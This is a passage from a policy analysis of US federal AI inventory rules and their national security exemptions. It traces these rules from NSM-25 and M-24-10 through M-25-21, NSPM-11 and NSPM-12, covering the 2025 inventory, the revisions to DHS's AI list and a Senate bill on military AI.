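The Act exempts the Defense Department as an organization, so the department's chatbot is left off the inventory. It has no exemption for the State Department's classified system, which therefore stays on. OMB instead required some public accounting for the chatbot and none for the classified system.

### NSM-25 and its inventory of high-impact AI

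In July 2024, while officials were still drafting the National Security Memorandum, a group of organizations and individuals wrote to the two White House officials in charge of it. They complained in their letter, published by the Brennan Center (2024), that "despite pledges of transparency, little is known" about the AI the government was deploying. Biden signed the memorandum, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024.

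The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires an inventory from the intelligence agencies and from any other agency, apart from the Executive Office of the President, that uses AI as part of a national security system. Each must inventory its "high-impact" AI every year and report on it to the head of the agency and the national security adviser.

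A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, contains the details. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights, safety or democratic values. The framework presumes that some uses qualify, including these:

- identifying or tracking people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or law enforcement action;
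- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist in order to inform decisions about their liberty, job or immigration status;
- determining a person's immigration classification, although AI may not make the final determination.

Each entry must describe the use, its purpose and expected benefits, its risks, and how the agency is managing those risks. The inventory must include uses for which the agency has waived one of the required safeguards. Department heads, rather than OMB, write the detailed instructions.

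This let some officials outside the agency see AI that M-24-10 had left out entirely. If the classified State Department system helped decide who could enter the country, for instance, the department would have to report it to the national security adviser. If the system only translated cables, it would probably not be high-impact, and the department would not have to list it under either policy. The new inventory was also not a substitute for the one in the 2022 Act, which is not limited to high-impact uses.

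Neither the framework nor M-24-10 required intelligence agencies to inventory their AI outside national security systems. The framework covers only AI in those systems, and it states that all federal AI falls under either the framework or M-24-10. An intelligence agency's other AI therefore fell under M-24-10, which exempted the agency from the inventory.

Neither document requires agencies to publish the high-impact inventory or the number of entries in it. The framework does require some other disclosures. The Defense Department, the Intelligence Community and other departments, as appropriate, must publish yearly totals of the waivers of the safeguards they have granted and of those still active. Department heads must maintain public lists of any prohibited or high-impact categories they add, with classified annexes where necessary. Privacy and civil liberties officials must report at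 least once a year, and agencies must release those reports as far as secrecy allows.

### The Defense Department's statement and the 2024 inventory

Around the end of 2024, the Defense Department's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* noted that the 2022 Act exempts the department from the inventory requirement. It added that the department was nonetheless compiling a first list of its AI uses for internal purposes, along the lines that civilian agencies have to follow. The department already had an AI inventory, which GAO had reviewed in March 2022, but the new list may have been a separate one for M-24-10.

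The department was also identifying uses that might affect rights or safety, and it reported granting no waivers from the safeguards. Its work included bringing medical devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration into compliance. These devices illustrate how much ordinary technology the exemption covers, since a civilian hospital agency would have to list the same AI.

The statement contains no count of use cases, either in total or for those affecting rights or safety. M-24-10 required the department to release these counts every year, but it is unclear whether the department ever did.

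Under the August instructions, the public inventories for 2024 exclude AI in national security systems, all AI in the Intelligence Community, and the Defense Department's individual use cases. They also exclude most research and development, and entries that civilian agencies withheld. Agencies had to list research projects that were already influencing decisions about individuals or that had an approved agreement to move into regular use.

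## The exemptions under the second Trump administration, 2025 to 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation removed section 10.1(i), the instruction OMB had cited in 2024 as its reason for leaving national security systems out of the inventories. Those systems remained exempt because M-24-10's own exclusion applied until OMB replaced the memorandum in April, and the 2020 order, which President Biden had left in force, still exempted AI in "defense or national security systems."

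### The legal basis after the revocation

The replacement, M-25-21, is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It cites the AI in Government Act, the 2022 Act, the 2020 order, and Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025 to remove barriers to AI development. For the 2025 inventories, OMB cited only the 2022 Act, the 2020 order, and M-25-21. In April 2026, the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page still attributed the inventory duty to the revoked order and M-24-10.

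Among these statutes and orders, only the 2020 order exempts national security systems. An agency can apparently extend this broad exemption by its own determination. M-25-21, however, imposes a separate inventory duty and uses only the title 44 definition of national security systems. A department that left its cargo-screening software off its inventory because it considered the software a national security matter might satisfy the order but would breach the memorandum. The boundary for civilian agencies therefore stayed where it had been in 2024.

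OMB cites sections 7225(d) and 7228 of the 2022 Act as the basis for exempting the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community. The same note also excuses them from describing their most important AI uses in a public strategy. OMB cites no law for exempting national security systems. A footnote says only that they "are governed through other policy." Its examples are the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence agencies' 2020 principles and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. None of these binds a civilian department that runs a national security system outside the Intelligence Community. NSM-25 did bind such departments at the time, but the footnote doesn't mention it.

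OMB let the 2022 Act override the 2020 order on two other points. M-25-21 covers independent regulatory agencies because the Act's definition of "agency" includes them. The order also exempts AI in common commercial products. OMB's 2025 instructions still require agencies to certify that they use such AI, on the ground that they cannot omit it entirely if they are "to fulfill statutory obligations." The same reasoning would bring civilian agencies' national security systems into the inventories, since the Act has no exemption for them either. OMB did not explain why it treated the two exemptions differently. One possible justification is that presidents have constitutional authority over national security secrets but no comparable authority over commercial software.

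### What agencies had to report

M-25-21 requires every agency except the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community to inventory its AI use cases at least once a year, send the inventory to OMB and post a public version. The memorandum keeps the 2024 exclusion for components of national security systems and again leaves open how to treat a tool that intelligence analysts share with other staff.

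The definition of "agency" also excludes government-owned laboratories that contractors run, including those that do defense research. But M-25-21 covers AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf, so a laboratory's work for the Department of Energy may still belong in that department's inventory.

M-25-21 contains no aggregate reporting requirement, so OMB had ended it before writing the instructions for 2025. A note in the table of deadlines at the end of the memorandum still describes the Defense Department as exempt from inventorying "individual use cases." That wording made sense in 2024, when the department had to publish totals instead. OMB gave no specific reason for dropping the totals, although the memorandum's stated aims include reducing "bureaucratic restrictions."

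The 2025 instructions keep all three exemptions. Civilian agencies must list AI uses that are in development, on trial, in operation or newly retired, and when in doubt they should "err on the side of inclusion." For 20 kinds of routine use, an agency can report each kind once, however many offices use it. These routine uses include transcribing meetings, drafting documents, writing code, managing cybersecurity controls and unlocking phones by facial recognition. An agency must still list any such use individually if it is "high-impact," meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety.

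The permitted grounds for withholding are the same as in 2024. The reporting form has a multiple-choice question on whether to withhold each use case but no separate field for the reason, though the answer choices may supply one. The larger change is that agencies no longer have to publish counts of what they withhold, so outsiders cannot tell how many entries an agency withheld, or whether it withheld any.

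An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a high-impact use if following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and it had to publish a summary of each active waiver by 3 April 2026. For use cases it has withheld, the agency must still publish how many have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each.

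These rules exempt the Intelligence Community but not the Defense Department. The department must therefore disclose something about a high-impact system outside its national security systems if it waives a safeguard, but it need not disclose anything about a system that follows every rule. It reported no waivers under M-24-10, and another report of none would not show how many high-impact systems it runs.

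### The 2025 inventory

The inventories came out late. Internal guidance from June 2025, obtained by the news site FedScoop, set a publication deadline of 2 December, which OMB moved to 28 January 2026 after a 43-day government shutdown. OMB published the combined inventory on 14 April, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). It lists 3,611 use cases, 1,818 of which agencies had deployed or piloted.

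The growth rate depends on which 2024 total is used. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a 105 percent increase from 1,757 in 2024 and counts 56 agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives 69 percent and counts 41 agencies. The lower rate matches the 2024 total of 2,133 given in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*; 1,757 is probably an earlier tally for the same year. Collective reporting may also hide some growth because it removes routine uses from the individual list.

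None of these figures measures all federal AI. OMB compiled the combined inventory from agencies' public lists, so it leaves out withheld entries as well as exempt systems. Brookings adds that agencies report on themselves, some offices are unsure what to include, and the entries do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body.

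Homeland Security's list drew the most attention. Law enforcement accounted for 86 of its 238 deployed uses, according to a news report excerpted in Briefly's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*. The list included Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app for agents' phones. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used the app since May 2025, FedScoop reported, about eight months before the department listed it. Neither agency belongs to the Intelligence Community, and the department evidently did not treat their uses as part of a national security system.

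In July 2026 the department posted a revised list, three months after the deadline for showing that its high-impact AI met the safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the two versions. The new one had more than 50 high-impact uses and filled in most of the missing information about safeguards, but some of the changes removed information:

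- CBP decided that an identity-checking tool for travelers was not high-impact after all. It gave no reason and erased the safeguard information it had already entered.
- ICE moved a license-plate reader back to pilot status, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted every safeguard field. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the safeguards.
- ICE had listed a translation tool used in immigration interviews as not yet deployed. The revised entry dates its deployment to June 2025.
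- ICE retired its "Hurricane Score," which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely a noncitizen was to abscond while awaiting a decision.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology credited the department with revisiting the list but called the revisions "puzzling and uneven." The CBP change seems the hardest to reconcile with the rules. M-25-21 requires agencies, as far as law and policy allow, to publish a summary and justification of each decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. Unless CBP published its reasons elsewhere, it seems not to have met that requirement. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded that the department and ICE had not met "even the minimal transparency standards" of the Trump administration.

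These reporting failures involve AI that the rules cover, so narrowing the national security exemptions would not fix them. One entry on the revised list does bear on the exemptions, Homeland Security's use of the Consular Consolidated Database. In 2023, the database was EPIC's main example of a system that an overbroad reading could exempt. Immigration officers use it to search visa applicants' data and to detect fraud with facial recognition. Homeland Security downgraded the entry from high-impact, this time with an explanation, but kept it on the public list. The department therefore did not adopt the reading that EPIC feared, at least for its own use of the database.

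OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventories by early December 2026. M-25-21 requires agencies to complete an inventory each year even without instructions, but they need the instructions to know the deadline and format.

### NSPM-11 and the high-impact inventory

Until June 2026, NSM-25 required agencies to inventory high-impact AI in their national security systems. Trump ended that requirement on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance." The associated guidance almost certainly includes the companion framework and its yearly public totals of waivers.

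NSPM-11 does not mention an AI inventory. An agency can keep its old list under its own policies, but the president no longer requires one. OMB instructs the State Department not to report AI in its classified systems, whatever the 2022 Act requires, and NSPM-11 removed the other way an official outside the department might have learned of the high-impact uses.

The administration could still require a new inventory. Section 3(c) of NSPM-11 gave the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB's director 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, with "implementation and reporting requirements." The White House wants the policy to be consistent "to the extent appropriate" with the rules for other systems, and names M-25-21 as an example. Since M-25-21 requires agencies to list all their AI use cases, a policy close to it would produce a longer list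 than NSM-25 did. But "reporting requirements" could equally mean reports on incidents or spending, and "to the extent appropriate" would let the drafters omit an inventory. The government does not appear to have published the policy by early December. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the rules may be secret.

Two other provisions of NSPM-11 would generate records, though not lists of uses. Agency heads must report to White House advisers when they keep a contract with a company whose conduct has repeatedly conflicted with the memorandum's policies. Defense, energy and intelligence officials had 120 days to begin building shared exchanges for data and AI models. The exchanges might serve as catalogs of available models, but they would not necessarily show how each agency used a model, such as to screen visa applicants or select targets.

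The White House justified the change by saying that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The new policy relies on the chain of command for accountability and requires commanders and agency heads to ensure that AI respects civil liberties and is not used for unlawful surveillance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) called such assurances "lip service." Agency heads who are responsible for every use of AI need some way to know what those uses are, such as an inventory, although an inventory alone would not prevent unlawful surveillance.

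### NSPM-12 and the inventory of systems

A week later, on 12 June, Trump created a different inventory. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* requires every agency to keep a list of the national security systems it owns or operates and to update it each year. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, and the intelligence agencies are not exempt.

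The list is for cybersecurity. Agencies must make it available to the director of the National Security Agency, who serves as "National Manager" for the security of these systems, and NSPM-12 has no provision for publishing it. At a minimum, agencies must list how many information systems they have in total, how many are national security systems and how many are not. They need not record whether a system uses AI. The State Department's classified cable system, for example, would count as one national security system whether or not it used AI, and an official reading the list might not be able to tell.

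The NSPM-12 list could still expose misuse of the exemption. If a civilian department leaves a tool off its AI inventory on the ground that the tool is part of a national security system, that system should be on the list. OMB is well placed to compare the two because it receives the AI inventories and, under section 5(e), oversees how civilian agencies outside the Intelligence Community comply with the rules for national security systems. But NSPM-12 does not require the comparison, which would work only if the agency's list named its systems, and the stated minimum does not require names.

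NSPM-12 also gave the Committee on National Security Systems 60 days, until 11 August, to set up a working group to "deconflict" which systems in civilian agencies count as national security systems. Civilian agencies had largely decided this for themselves. The group could decide, for example, whether access by intelligence analysts makes a whole visa database a national security system. Its decision would affect the AI inventories because M-25-21 uses the same title 44 definition. NSPM-12 does not require the group to publish its decisions or consider their effect on public reporting.

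NSPM-12's definition covers more military and intelligence systems than M-25-21's. It adds those covered by two other provisions of title 44, which concern Defense Department and intelligence systems whose compromise would badly damage the agency's mission. A Defense Department system could therefore appear on the security list and still be subject to M-25-21's safeguards for high-impact AI.

NSPM-12 rescinds National Security Directive 42, from 1990, and National Security Memorandum 8, from 2022, the two directives OMB had cited in 2024 as governing national security systems. In their place, it re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems with four members, from the Defense Department, the intelligence director's office, OMB and the National Security Agency. A National Security Council staff member chairs it. The committee can issue directives that bind every agency with a national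 security system, and the National Manager can issue emergency orders. Civilian security standards are the minimum unless the committee provides otherwise. The national security label therefore still brings the strict security duties that OMB relied on in 2024 to deter its misuse.

### Legislation in Congress

The administration made its 2026 changes through executive action, a pattern the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in its analysis of NSPM-11, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Executive action cannot change the statutory exemptions for the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community. Congress would have to amend them, and an annual defense or intelligence authorization bill would be a natural place to do so, since the 2022 Act passed as part of one.

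Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would require the Defense Department to inform Congress about "high-consequence" AI, a category that includes support for lethal targeting, some cyber operations, autonomous weapons and the analysis of individuals inside the United States. It would not repeal section 7225(d) or require an inventory, public or classified.

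The department would have to notify the House and Senate armed services committees at least 15 days before it first deployed a category of such AI, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. The notice would describe the application, its mission, its testing and safeguards, and the people accountable for it. Because the requirement applies to the first deployment of a category, the committees might be told about the first targeting tool but not about later ones. The bill sets a stricter rule for the weapons it permits, requiring the department to certify each system to the congressional defense committees 30 days before fielding it. The bill also requires an annual briefing on high-consequence AI and notice of security incidents within seven days.

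Confidential notices avoid the main objection to a public list, which is that an adversary could read it. They would also give Congress information that, under NSM-25, went only to agency heads and the national security adviser. A likely objection is delay, since the White House complained about bureaucracy three days after Gillibrand introduced the bill, though the 48-hour exception partly addresses this. The bill would reveal little about the department's more ordinary AI. For example, a personnel chatbot that is neither secret nor dangerous would remain outside both the public inventory and the notices to Congress.
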